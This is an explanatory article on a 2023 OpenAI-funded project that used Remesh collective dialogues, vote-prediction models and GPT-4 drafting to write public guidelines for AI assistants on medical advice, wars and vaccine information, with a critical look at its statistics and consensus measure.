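# Collective dialogues on Remesh for drafting AI behavior guidelines

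## The OpenAI grant and the idea of a collective dialogue

A collective dialogue is a moderated text session in which many people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. In 2023 a small team used such sessions to draft rules for AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The team recruited about 4,700 people in the United States and ran the sessions on the platform Remesh. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 turned the answers with the widest agreement into draft rules. Experts and more members of the public then helped revise the drafts, and a final sample voted on them.

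This work produced three sets of guidelines, on medical advice, on wars and conflicts, and on vaccine information. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, found that between 75% and 81% of the final voters supported each set. Even in the demographic group that liked each set least, support was 70% to 75%. Each full run of the process covered one issue, took about two weeks, and drew on around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes.

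### The grant program

The money came from Democratic Inputs to AI, a program that OpenAI's nonprofit arm announced on May 25, 2023. Perrigo reports in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* that earlier that month, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had sought help from Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, a website where large groups vote on one another's short statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described the ambition to Perrigo: "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences."

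OpenAI's call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic processes that could decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and reach a decision by a transparent method. Each team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 participants, and publish a report by October 20, 2023. It also had to release its code under an open-source license. OpenAI planned to announce the winners on July 14, which left the teams about three months.

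OpenAI confined the grants to questions about model behavior, meaning how an assistant responds to users' requests, because it could change a model according to a recommendation and compare it with the unchanged one. The program excluded the economic effects of AI and the distribution of its benefits. One sample question in the call concerned the conditions, "if any", under which assistants should be allowed to give medical, financial or legal advice. Konya and colleagues worded their version as "How should AI assistants handle requests for medical advice?", which moves the emphasis from whether assistants should give advice to how they should handle the request. Teams could also write their own questions, and this team wrote questions about wars and vaccines.

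The participants' decisions would not bind OpenAI. The company wrote that the specific answers mattered less than progress in the process, and that it saw the experiments as complementing government regulation, not replacing it. In VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*, Teddy Lee of OpenAI said the company also wanted to see what people already working in the field would choose to focus on.

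OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) says that far more than ten teams were qualified, and that a joint committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten for their range of backgrounds and approaches. One of the other winners held small-group video calls with an AI facilitator, and another collected test cases and judgments on them, as in case law. In the same account, OpenAI announced a team that would build public input into its models, but that work came after the grants.

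### The team and its interests

Andrew Konya is a co-founder and the chief scientist of Remesh, the company whose platform the experiment tested. He built the AI tools for the process, then designed and tested it with Lisa Schirch, a professor of peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, and Colin Irwin, a research fellow at the University of Liverpool. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the speakers' list for a demonstration day held that September, also lists Konya as a consultant to the United Nations and Irwin as a liaison to the UN for WAPOR, an association of public opinion researchers. The fourth author, Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, advised on design and implementation.

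Konya's position matters when reading the results because Remesh stands to gain if AI companies and governments adopt the method. The people who designed the method also evaluated it. The authors list his affiliation under the title and have published their code and data, so outsiders can check the percentages. The data doesn't show how the sessions would have gone with other moderators, other questions or a rival platform.

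Ovadya advised the funded team and also had a role on OpenAI's side of the grant. The blogger phain (2023), in *【和訳】AIのルールはどのように決めるべきなのか*, reproduced OpenAI's call with a Japanese translation, and that copy lists him on the application advisory committee with Megill and the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore. Two of the ideas at the center of the process also came from his earlier writing. One is what he calls a collective response system, in which people respond to a prompt and then evaluate each other's responses. OpenAI's call named such systems among its inspirations. The other is bridging-based ranking, a way of picking out answers that appeal across divides, which he developed with Luke Thorburn. These ties don't show that Ovadya had a say in choosing the team, and OpenAI (2023) names only Konya, Schirch and Irwin as members in its list of funded projects. The AI & Democracy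 Foundation, where Ovadya is chief executive, now lists Konya on its team.

### Two problems and two models

Konya and colleagues set out to address two problems. The first is that people disagree. Some may want an assistant to suggest treatments, while others may want it to refuse. A single rule cannot satisfy both, so anyone who writes a policy on the public's behalf has to decide which views to include. The second is that good policy on most issues takes knowledge that most people lack. Writing a rule that ranks medical sources by reliability, for instance, requires knowing how doctors rank them.

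For the first problem, the authors drew on peace negotiation. A mediator between hostile parties looks for points that all of them can already accept, and establishing those points makes harder questions more manageable. Final peace agreements often also include trade-offs, in which each side gives something up to get something else. The authors acknowledge this, but their process has no step for such bargaining. It looks for common ground and builds the policy from that. They concede that the process does not directly handle cases where a decision is necessary and no common ground exists.

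Common ground is hard to find when people disagree about the facts. To address this, the authors borrowed from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents hear balanced evidence on an issue, discuss it at length and make recommendations. From these they took the idea of informing people first, letting them weigh one another's views, and only then asking what they want.

The team did not want to hold an assembly itself, because one can take months to organize and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. They argue that a collective dialogue does a similar job in hours or days, for thousands of dollars and with a staff of a few people. They put the cost of running the whole process at around $10,000. This comparison makes the method look somewhat cheaper than it is, because the itemized amounts, from $9,544 to $12,000, cover only participant recruitment. They leave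 out the facilitators' working time and whatever an ordinary customer would pay for Remesh, while an assembly's budget normally has to cover its organizers as well. The method would probably still be much cheaper if everything were counted, but the team does not give a full accounting. At the September demonstration, the team said that GPT-powered tools had shortened to two weeks a process that might take six months in a peacekeeping setting.

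To address the second problem, expertise, the process alternated between the public and experts. Konya and colleagues say a policy can improve along two axes. *Representativeness* is how well it reflects what an informed public agrees on, and *quality* is how clear and unambiguous it is and how well it reflects expert knowledge. Public input raises the first and expert input the second, so the draft passes from the public to experts and back to the public before the final vote. The team admits that the two axes simplify what people want from a policy. It could measure public support but had no objective measure of quality, and it told the September audience that it is hard to optimize for something one cannot measure.

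### Earlier dialogues for the United Nations

The technique came out of peacemaking. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023), first presented at a workshop in 2019, explains that mediators need to know what a population wants as this changes during a conflict. With existing tools, such as surveys and focus groups, they had to choose between the flexibility of a live conversation and a sample large enough to be statistically reliable. The paper proposes a live exchange in which a moderator asks a large group a question, receives written answers and votes within minutes, and uses them to choose the next question. Three of the four authors, including Konya, worked at Remesh, and the fourth, Daanish Masood, worked at the UN. In a deliberately low-risk first trial, about 110 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, discussed topics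 that included their experience of that work.

Next, on June 8 and 9, 2020, more than 500 Yemenis spent three hours online answering questions about a ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian aid. No active UN mediation had used the technology before, according to *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, an article from the office of the UN envoy for Yemen (OSESGY). Two participants whom the office interviewed valued the anonymity, and one said that it had let Yemenis talk freely. Both also had complaints. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, had to keep refreshing the page because of slow internet. Muna Luqman, who founded an aid organization, left most of the open-ended questions unanswered because the session moved on before she could finish typing. Her complaint concerns a central part of the method, because participants vote on each other's written answers.

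The sessions in Libya were larger. UNSMIL, the UN mission there, held a two-hour dialogue with about 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30 in October 2020, just before a series of meetings with young people. A second session, in January 2021, also had 1,000 participants. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76% of them favored holding national elections on December 24 of that year and 69% said the country needed a unified interim executive until then. According to *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025), Stephanie Williams, the UN official who led the session, brought the findings of such dialogues to the negotiating parties and the Security Council.

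A session in Iraq in September 2021 was much smaller, with about 85 active participants according to UN Web TV's *Marwa's Election*. The head of the UN mission there talked with voters about their hopes and concerns ahead of the October elections (UN Iraq, 2021). Konya and colleagues cite the session as a precedent alongside Yemen and Libya. The UN has since used Remesh in more than 20 contexts, with up to 1,000 participants at a time, according to the Finnish peace foundation CMI (2026).

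These sessions show that the format can work with a thousand people under difficult conditions, and that some diplomats found the results worth bringing into negotiations. They are weaker evidence that the results represented the views of whole populations. Wählisch and Kufus, who have both worked on such dialogues, note that the Yemen session was restricted to representatives of civil society, while the Libyan ones relied on an open call, which favors people who are online and willing to respond. Martin Griffiths, the UN envoy for Yemen, acknowledged limits of reach and representation. Ali Altiok, a doctoral student who has studied both cases, is much more critical. He found in preliminary work that the tools worsened the effects of unequal internet access and created new privacy concerns. Most of the favorable accounts come from the UN or from people who helped run the dialogues.

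Unlike the UN sessions, the 2023 project recruited paid participants to match the population. It also aimed to produce a written set of rules, whereas the UN had wanted information for its mediators.

### What "informed public will" means

The authors say that they aim for policies that reflect "informed public will", and the phrase rests on several more basic ideas.

A *representative sample* is a group whose makeup matches that of a larger population on chosen traits, such as age, gender and political party. The team recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced its samples against the US census. Balancing only matches the chosen traits, so a sample can have the right share of young people and still like AI more than the population does.

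OpenAI describes *deliberation* as a process that brings out opinions, helps people understand each other and leads them to reconsider their views. On Remesh, participants do this by reading and voting on each other's answers, without talking to one another directly.

Konya and colleagues treat an answer as a point of consensus when it has comparatively high agreement in every *segment*, meaning a demographic group such as Republicans or people aged 18 to 24. This is a lower bar than the usual sense of consensus, in which everyone agrees or at least nobody objects. In one of their examples, 60% of the least favorable segment agreed with the answer behind a draft rule, so up to 40% of that segment did not.

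*Bridging* means preferring answers with support across segments over answers that are merely popular overall. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. One answer wins 90% of the Democrats and 50% of the Republicans, or 70% overall. Another wins 68% and 66%, or 67% overall. The second answer ranks higher on the team's measure, *bridging agreement*, which is the lowest level of agreement in any segment, because its lowest figure is 66% and the first answer's is 50%.

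Informed public will is roughly what a representative sample agrees on across its demographic segments, after its members have learned about the issue and seen what others think. The team had to choose how to interpret each word in the phrase. For "informed", it decided what participants would learn and gave everyone the same material, whatever they already knew. For "public", it chose the United States, though it told the September audience that its goal was to align AI with humanity overall and that it had started with the easier part. For "will", it chose agreement across groups, though it could have used a majority vote or some measure of how strongly people feel.

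That last choice has a consequence that the approval figures do not show. OpenAI reports that in every session the team found a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to restrict which questions an assistant may answer, whatever the reason. Majority voting overrode them. Bridging would protect such people if they made up most of one segment, because their objections would lower that segment's figure. If they are spread thinly across all ages, religions and parties, no segment's figure moves much, and an answer they firmly reject can still rank as common ground.

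## How a Remesh session estimates agreement from a few votes each

Ranking answers by their lowest agreement in any segment requires an agreement figure for every answer in every segment. With hundreds of participants, nobody has time to vote on every answer, so Remesh collects a few votes from each person and uses a statistical model to predict the rest. Errors in those predictions can affect the guidelines, because the team used the resulting figures to pick the answers that GPT-4 turned into rules.

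### What a participant does

A participant joins by clicking a link and first answers questions about age, gender, religion, political party and similar traits. The software later uses the answers to work out agreement by segment. In the first dialogue of each process run that Konya and colleagues describe, participants next learned what to expect and why honest answers mattered. They then received teaching material about AI assistants and about the issue, such as medical advice. Remesh can show such material as text, images or video.

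Participants then answered two groups of open questions. In the first, they described their views and experiences and weighed trade-offs. In the second, they said what they thought an assistant should do and suggested policies. Only answers to the second group were used in drafting the rules.

For each open question, participants type one answer and then vote on other people's answers, which appear without names. In an agree/disagree vote, they say whether they agree with a single answer, and in a pair vote, they pick the better of two. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya et al., 2023), Remesh draws the answers at random, with the same chance for each, and asks for equal numbers of the two kinds of vote.

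The random draw is meant to give every answer a fair chance of being considered. On an ordinary online forum, people often upvote posts because they are funny, and the top posts then attract more readers and votes.

A pair vote for "refer the user to a doctor" over "refuse to answer" doesn't show whether the person likes both answers or dislikes both. Agree/disagree votes do, but they don't show which of two acceptable answers the person prefers. In their trial with Mechanical Turk workers, Bilich and colleagues found that a roughly equal mix of the two kinds of vote gave close to the best predictions of agree/disagree votes.

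Remesh expects each participant to cast 15 to 20 votes on a two-minute question in a live session, according to its help center page *How many votes were cast on an each response?*. Participants can write for the first 80% of the time. The software then submits their answers automatically and moves them on to voting. Someone who writes until the cutoff has 24 seconds left to vote, or less than two seconds a vote at the expected rate. Slow writers therefore probably cast fewer votes than others, or vote more hurriedly.

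When voting closes in a live session, each participant sees the percentage of the group that agrees with their own answer. They can also look at a small set of other answers with the percentage for each. The software picks this set so that everyone has at least one answer in it that they prefer to nearly all the others, which gives strongly held minority views a place. The percentages in both displays are estimates that rely on predicted votes, because most of the group never saw any given answer.

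The moderator sees more, including the common topics and the level of agreement in each segment, and can add a follow-up question on the spot. A typical session lasts about an hour and has around 30 open questions, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), a report on later dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, gives a figure of about ten open questions, taking 15 to 60 minutes.

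### Live and asynchronous sessions

The team also ran asynchronous sessions, in which people start and finish when they like and work through a fixed list of questions. They write and vote as in a live session, but they don't see the set of representative answers or how much the group agreed with their own answer. A moderator can change the questions partway through, but only people who arrive afterwards see the change. Both formats give the organizers the same kinds of results.

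Konya and colleagues describe a trade-off between live and asynchronous sessions. An asynchronous session is easier to organize because nobody has to be online at a set time, but the moderator can't react during the session and participants don't get the feedback that might bring their views closer together. For the first dialogue, the team planned to have a moderator who could ask new questions when something unexpected came up. The second dialogue, which collected comments on a finished draft, was typically asynchronous.

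Remesh's self-paced version asks each participant for ten votes per question once enough voting data has come in, compared with 15 to 20 in a two-minute live question. In the self-paced version, participants vote on answers from people who came before them, so early participants never judge later answers. If the software applies that rule strictly, the last answer gets no votes, and its agreement figure is entirely predicted.

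### How few votes there are

Each run of the process collected about 5,000 answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 votes per answer. Because a participant gives one answer to each question, each person also cast about 20 votes per question, in line with what Remesh expects for live sessions. If half of those votes were pair votes, each person cast about ten agree/disagree votes on a question with several hundred answers.

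In a public Remesh dataset on the right to assemble, 307 people cast 7,547 agree/disagree votes on 1,296 answers. A table with a row for each person and a column for each answer has 397,872 cells, so the votes are enough to fill about 2% of it. On average, that is roughly 25 votes per person and six per answer.

Six votes are far too few to measure an answer's support directly. If 60% of the whole group would agree with an answer, there is still a 46% chance that at most three of six randomly chosen voters will agree with it, so it would often appear to have the support of half the group or less.

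Each answer gets even fewer votes from any one segment. One question in the vaccine run had 273 participants, of whom 82 were under 34. If each participant cast ten agree/disagree votes, an average answer would receive about ten votes, only about three of them from people under 34. The software still displays a percentage for that segment, which has to come almost entirely from predictions about people who never saw the answer.

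### Predicting the missing votes

Konya and colleagues call this step elicitation inference, and other researchers call it preference inference. If two people have voted alike so far, one person's vote on a new answer helps predict the other's. Remesh's customer help page *Percent Agree* compares this to how Netflix and Amazon make recommendations.

With so few votes each, two people may not have voted on any of the same answers. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a model called STUMP, which uses the text of the answers as well as the votes. If someone agrees that an assistant should cite medical journals, STUMP can use that vote to predict their view of an answer about citing scientific research, even if nobody has voted on both.

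STUMP starts with a language model, which converts each answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then multiplies this list by a table of learned weights to get a shorter list, the answer's vector. Each person also has a vector, which starts out as random numbers. To predict a vote, the system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. A function called the *sigmoid* turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

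probability of agreeing = σ(u · v), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here u is the person's vector, v is the answer's vector, and u · v is the score. A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities. Training repeatedly adjusts the people's vectors and the shared weights until the model assigns high probabilities to the votes people actually cast. The original version also adjusts for the context in which people gave their answers.

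In an invented example, the answer "refer people to official health sources" has the vector (0.5, 2.0), and three people have not yet voted on it.

| Person | Person's vector | Score | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.4, 1.2) | 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.0 = 2.6 | 93% |
| Ben | (1.0, −0.6) | 1.0 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 2.0 = −0.7 | 33% |
| Carla | (−0.8, 0.3) | −0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.2 | 55% |

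Real vectors are longer, and their entries are hard to interpret. If Carla now votes that she disagrees with this answer, training will change her vector so that the score falls. Her predicted agreement with similar answers will fall too.

Finally, Remesh turns the scores into a percentage for the group. It counts everyone whose score is above zero and divides by the number of people who answered the question. By that rule, Ana and Carla agree and Ben does not, so agreement is 67%. Bilich and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities, which here would give 60%. Remesh's figure is higher because it counts Carla as a full supporter, although the model gives her only about a 55% chance of agreeing. For a hundred people like Carla, Remesh's rule would give 100% agreement, while averaging would give about 55%. Real groups are more mixed, but the example shows how counting can exaggerate a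 weak tendency.

Using the text also carries the risk of treating opposing statements as similar. Developers mostly train and test embedding models on tasks such as search, which reward placing texts on the same topic close together. Few people would agree with both "the assistant should refer people to the CDC" and "the assistant should never refer people to the CDC", even though they share a topic. STUMP's learned weights can correct for this, but only as far as the available votes show the difference.

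According to Konya, Qiu and colleagues, the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of people and answers grow. If this holds, a session with ten times as many people takes no more of each person's time. Their claim is about approximating individual views, and good predictions for individuals don't guarantee good figures for a group.

### Why accurate predictions can give wrong percentages

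In the first trial, with about 15 votes per person, Bilich and colleagues correctly predicted 70% to 80% of the votes they had held back for testing. They estimated that the agreement figure for an answer had a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points.

That second number measures the uncertainty in the model's estimates, assuming the model correctly represents how people vote. To check that assumption, the team would have needed many more real votes on each answer. The team compared two ways of calculating the uncertainty, and the results differed by only about 0.2 points, but both used the same underlying model.

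The first number can also be misleading because the same accuracy can produce different estimates of agreement. Suppose 60 out of 100 people agree with an answer and a model predicts 80 of the 100 votes correctly. If it gets ten supporters and ten opponents wrong, the mistakes cancel out and its estimate is 60%, which is correct. If all 20 mistakes are about supporters, its estimate is 40%.

In September 2026, researchers published a test of several prediction methods for this problem, including STUMP. They used 14 public consultations from Polis, Remesh and a third platform called Make. The smallest had 126 participants and the largest had more than 54,000, who wrote in 22 languages. The three from Remesh had about 300 people each and covered the right to assemble, US foreign relations and campus protests. The researchers trained each method on 70% of the votes, tuned it on 15% and tested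 it on the remaining 15%.

They measured individual predictions by *balanced accuracy*, which averages a method's success rates on real "agree" votes and real "disagree" votes, so a method can't score well by always predicting the more common vote. They also introduced measures of a method's predictions taken together. One, on *approval rates*, checks whether the method's estimate of the share of people who approve of each answer is statistically plausible given the real votes. Another, *consensus distortion*, measures how far a method misstates agreement within demographic groups. The researchers could calculate it for only three consultations, two of them from Remesh, because the others lacked demographic data.

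Accuracy was only weakly related to the other measures. Differences in balanced accuracy accounted for about 5% of the variation in approval-rate scores and 13% of the variation in consensus distortion between political groups. The most accurate method, a type of neural network that treats votes as links between people and answers, ranked fifth on approval rates and sixth on consensus distortion.

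STUMP was slightly less accurate than the leading method but distorted the overall picture much less, and the researchers judged it the best compromise. They required a score above 0.95 on approval rates for plausible results, and no method achieved this in any of the 14 consultations. A simpler relative of STUMP that ignores the text of the answers had the lowest average consensus distortion, at 21.7 points. The researchers concluded that existing methods fall short of what democratic processes should accept.

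More votes per person would solve only part of the problem. The 2022 STUMP paper found no gain in accuracy beyond five votes per person. In the newer test, balanced accuracy and consensus distortion kept improving as researchers supplied more votes, but the approval-rate scores hardly changed.

These results don't directly give the error for the 2023 guidelines. The 21.7 points may partly reflect having too few test votes. In the right-to-assemble consultation, the test votes were 15% of the total, or about 1,130. That is less than one per answer, even before they are divided among demographic groups. With one real vote, measured agreement can only be 0% or 100%, so even a perfect estimate of 60% would appear to be off by 40 or 60 points. The third consultation in this average, on German taxation, had only 25 proposals and nearly 100 test votes for each, so its contribution should be more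 reliable.

The tested version of STUMP was also weaker than the original in at least one way. The researchers removed the part that adjusts for context because only the Remesh data included the information it needs. They also left out pair votes because the other platforms don't collect them. Remesh normally collects as many pair votes as agree/disagree votes, so its own model has about twice as many votes to learn from.

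Remesh may not have used STUMP itself in 2023. Konya and colleagues cite the STUMP paper and say that the platform's main model combined a language model with learned vectors, which matches STUMP's design, but they also say that Remesh used various models. The company's model may well have done better than the tested version, but outsiders can't tell how much better without a session in which many more people vote on each answer.

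### How errors affect the choice of answers

Errors matter more in a ranking by lowest segment than in one by overall support. Overall support is an average over everyone, so some errors cancel out. The lowest figure comes from a single segment, often a small one, and is the segment figure most likely to contain a large downward error.

Suppose true agreement with an answer is 60% in each of ten segments, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of five points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 52%. Real segments overlap (the same person may be a woman, a Republican and over 55), so the effect would probably be smaller. It would still push good answers down the list, most of all where the estimates are least certain.

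Konya, Thorburn and colleagues recognized this danger in their later work. They wrote that when there are many demographic groups, the ranking can exclude an answer that bridges an important divide merely because the model predicts low agreement in one subgroup, "perhaps incorrectly". They therefore added a second way of selecting answers, which the 2023 process didn't have.

Errors can also rank the wrong answer first. If one answer's lowest true figure is 62% and another's is 58%, independent errors with a standard deviation of five points in each figure will put the second answer above the first more than a quarter of the time. The team selected from hundreds of answers, and some of those near the top were probably there because errors raised their estimates.

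A different error would create false agreement. If a model has few votes from young people and predicts that they think like everyone else, their estimated percentage will move toward the average and hide real opposition among them. An answer would then rank highly for agreement across groups that actually disagree about it.

These errors could change which ideas reached the first draft, but they don't carry over into the reported 75–81% support. In the third dialogue, about 1,000 people voted on the guidelines themselves, so the figure has ordinary sampling error and doesn't depend on predictions about answers people never saw. Experts and the second group of participants could also repair a poor draft, though they were less likely to notice that a popular idea was missing from it.

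### Eleven answers at 55%

Konya and colleagues reproduce a screenshot of Remesh's results from the vaccine run. Participants answered a question about how the AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus or widespread debate exists. The screenshot lists eleven answers, all with 55% agreement overall. Several contradict one another, as the five below show. The last column gives the lowest agreement among the seven age, religion and gender segments visible in the screenshot.

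| Answer, in summary | Overall | Lowest visible segment |
|---|---|---|
| Give all available information and refer people to the CDC | 55% | 46% (under 34) |
| Give only information from the AMA | 55% | 46% (under 34) |
| Explain the debate and the arguments in it | 55% | 51% (not religious) |
| Avoid the topic and leave it to professionals | 55% | 51% (female) |
| Nobody should take the vaccine before proper human studies | 55% | 51% (55 and over) |

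The list appears to be sorted by overall agreement, which could explain the equal percentages. The question had 273 answers. If their figures were spread over 50 percentage points, each whole number would have five or six answers on average, with more near the middle. A screenshot taken partway down the list could therefore easily show eleven answers with the same rounded figure.

The contradictions are harder to dismiss. If 55% of people agree that the AI should give all available information and 55% agree that it should avoid the topic, at least 10% must agree with both. Some people may actually have done so, perhaps because they liked the advice to rely on professionals and paid less attention to the rest. The model may also have overestimated support for one or both answers. It's impossible to tell from the votes, because each person cast only about ten agree/disagree votes and probably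 no one voted on both answers.

The segment figures also vary very little between similar answers. Four of the eleven answers recommend good or trusted sources in different words, and for all four, agreement is 59–61% among religious participants, 48–49% among nonreligious ones, 53–54% among men and 57–58% among women. The pattern could be real, since people who like one of these answers may well like the others. A model that uses the text would also tend to produce it, because it gives similar predictions for answers with similar wording. With only about ten agree/disagree votes per answer, the raw votes would almost certainly have varied much more.

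Ranking these eleven answers by agreement in their lowest visible segment would place "avoid the topic" above "give all available information", 51% to 46%. The 46% is an estimate for 82 people under 34, about three of whom would have voted on the answer, so the five-point gap is weak grounds for preferring one policy to its opposite. But these answers may not have influenced the guidelines, because the team gave GPT-4 only the answers with the highest bridging agreement.

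## How widely agreed answers became policy clauses

After a first dialogue, Konya and colleagues had up to 300 answers to each open question, with an estimate of how many people in each segment agreed with each answer. They used five steps to turn these answers into the dozen or so rules they needed for an AI assistant. Software did much of the drafting, but people decided which drafts to keep and how to change them.

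### The five steps

Before a run begins, the organizers decide which question the policy should answer and which public it should represent. Each step then uses the previous step's output.

| Step | Input | Who does the work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn public views | The question and the chosen public | 250–300 people in the first dialogue | Answers, with agreement by segment |
| 2. Draft | Those answers | GPT-4, then the facilitators | A first draft of 7–15 clauses |
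| 3. Expert revision | The first draft | Experts and facilitators | A clearer, better-informed draft |
| 4. Public revision | The experts' draft | Another 250–300 people in the second dialogue, then the facilitators | Final guidelines and a citizens' statement |
| 5. Final vote | The guidelines and the statement | 1,000 people in the third dialogue | Support for each clause and for the whole set |

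The experts, whom the facilitators found through their personal networks, included AI policy specialists, doctors and medical researchers, UN staff, and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan dialogues about vaccines. The experts suggested changes and pointed out gaps, and the facilitators rewrote the draft. This could take several rounds.

In the second dialogue, participants said whether they supported each section of the draft, what worried them about it and what would improve it. The facilitators could then revise the draft to address the concerns of people who didn't support it. Participants also gave reasons for and against supporting the guidelines. The facilitators compiled the most widely agreed reasons into the *citizens' statement*, which voters in the third dialogue saw alongside the final text. The name comes from reviews in which a panel of citizens deliberates on a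 ballot measure and writes up the arguments. The paper acknowledges that its version may not meet the same standard of deliberation.

After the vote, the team had GPT-4 compare every clause with every article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and label each pair consistent, neutral or conflicting. GPT-4 found no conflicts in any of the three sets. But it labeled 73% to 87% of the pairs neutral, so most comparisons matched a clause with a right that had little to do with it.

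Each two-week run drew on 1,500 to 1,600 people.

| Run | First dialogue | Second dialogue | Third dialogue | Recruitment cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 250 | 250 | 1,000 | $12,000 | $8.00 |
| Wars and conflicts | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | $9,651 | $6.03 |
| Vaccine information | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | $9,544 | $5.97 |

These are the numbers of people recruited, and about 90% of them finished their session. The costs cover only recruitment, and participants earned $12 to $15 an hour. Even if all the money went to pay, participants spent an average of at most about half an hour in the war and vaccine runs and about 40 minutes in the medical run.

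### Choosing answers by their least favorable segment

For each question that asked what an assistant should do, the team kept the answers with the highest bridging agreement. If a1, a2 and so on up to aN are the shares of N segments that agree with an answer, then its bridging agreement is

b = min(a1, a2, …, aN)

This formula's inputs are mostly predictions of votes that nobody cast. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) showed in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* that such predictions can misstate support within groups. Even with perfectly accurate figures, the formula involves a choice about whose agreement should count. The following example uses two invented answers and three segments of equal size.

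| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 80% | 78% | 40% | 66% | 40% |
| Answer B | 60% | 58% | 56% | 58% | 56% |

A ranks first by average agreement, but B ranks first by minimum agreement. Konya and colleagues compare their measure to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, with each segment treated as one person. They say that, in practice, the answers it ranks highest tend to have high overall agreement and low polarization, which they define as the gap between the highest and lowest segments. That gap is 40 points for A and 4 for B.

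Eight fewer people in every 100 agree with B than with A. B also doesn't have strong support in any segment, since at least two people in five in each one don't agree with it. The case for B is that it doesn't go against most members of any segment.

That case is weaker when the unhappy segment is small. Suppose segment 3 makes up only 10% of the population and the other two 45% each. Overall agreement with A rises to 75%, against 59% for B, but the minimums stay at 40% and 56%, so B still comes first. The authors acknowledge both problems, that their measure ignores the size of segments and that the least agreeable one decides the result. In an appendix they offer a more general formula:

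R = (w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wN·aN) / (w1 + w2 + … + wN), where wj = e^(α(b − aj)) · sj^β

R is a weighted average of the segments' agreement. Here aj is the agreement in segment j, sj is that segment's share of the population, and b is again the lowest agreement in any segment. The number α sets how much extra weight goes to the less favorable segments. The number β sets how much a segment's size matters. Particular settings give familiar measures:

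| α | β | What R becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Overall agreement, with every person counting equally |
| 0 | 1/2 | An average weighted by the square root of each segment's size |
| Very large | 0 | Bridging agreement |
| In between | 0 | A softer version, in which the lowest segment counts most but not exclusively |

With α at 0, the exponential term is 1 for every segment, so only size matters. As α grows, the weight of every segment above the lowest shrinks toward zero, and R approaches b. The square-root setting is a compromise on size, and in the example with the small segment it gives 10% of the population about 19% of the weight.

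For the two answers above, with segments of equal size, β makes no difference and the order depends on α. A leads by 66% to 58% at α = 0 and by 58.6% to 57.9% at α = 2. The order flips at an α of about 2.2. B leads by 58% to 49% at α = 5, and by 56% to 40% for very large α. The mathematics does not determine whether α should be above or below the point where the order flips. The authors call the choice of measure an open question whose answer may depend on the situation. In 2023 they used only the minimum.

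The result also depends on how the organizers divide participants into segments. The team used demographic traits but noted that segments could instead be clusters of people who vote alike, as on Polis. If the small group who opposed any restriction on an assistant's answers formed such a cluster, an answer they rejected could no longer rank as common ground.

### How GPT-4 drafted and scored the clauses

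The team then ran the selected answers through a chain of GPT-4 prompts, one open question at a time:

1. **Summarize.** GPT-4 summarizes the ideas in the answers with the highest bridging agreement.
2. **Draft.** GPT-4 receives this summary, the answers themselves and two sample clauses, and writes a set of new clauses.
3. **Match.** For each clause, the software looks for the answer that best supports it, using a measure of similarity in meaning together with another GPT-4 prompt.
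4. **Rate.** GPT-4 assesses how strongly that answer supports the clause, and the software converts the assessment to a number from 0 to 1. The authors call this number the entailment score.
5. **Multiply.** The software multiplies the entailment score by the answer's bridging agreement. The result is the clause's *justification score*.

Finally, the software merges the clauses from all the questions into one list, ranks them by justification score and shows each one next to the answer that supports it.

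The two sample clauses in the prompt may have influenced the drafts, since language models tend to imitate the content of examples as well as their form. One clause requires an assistant to keep its information accurate and well sourced, and the other requires it to help people engage with political topics without persuading them. All three final sets call for good sources, and the one on wars bars the assistant from taking sides. But participants had asked for reputable sources in their own answers, so the samples may have added little. Running the chain again with different samples would be an easy way to settle this.

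The published example of a scored clause comes from the vaccine run. A participant had written that *if* a user clearly intends to use vaccine information to make a decision about their health, the AI should prioritize reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. GPT-4 matched this answer to a clause titled "Provide Reputable Sources", which says that the AI should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies to support its information. It rated the support at 0.8. The answer's bridging agreement was 0.6, so the justification score was

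0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

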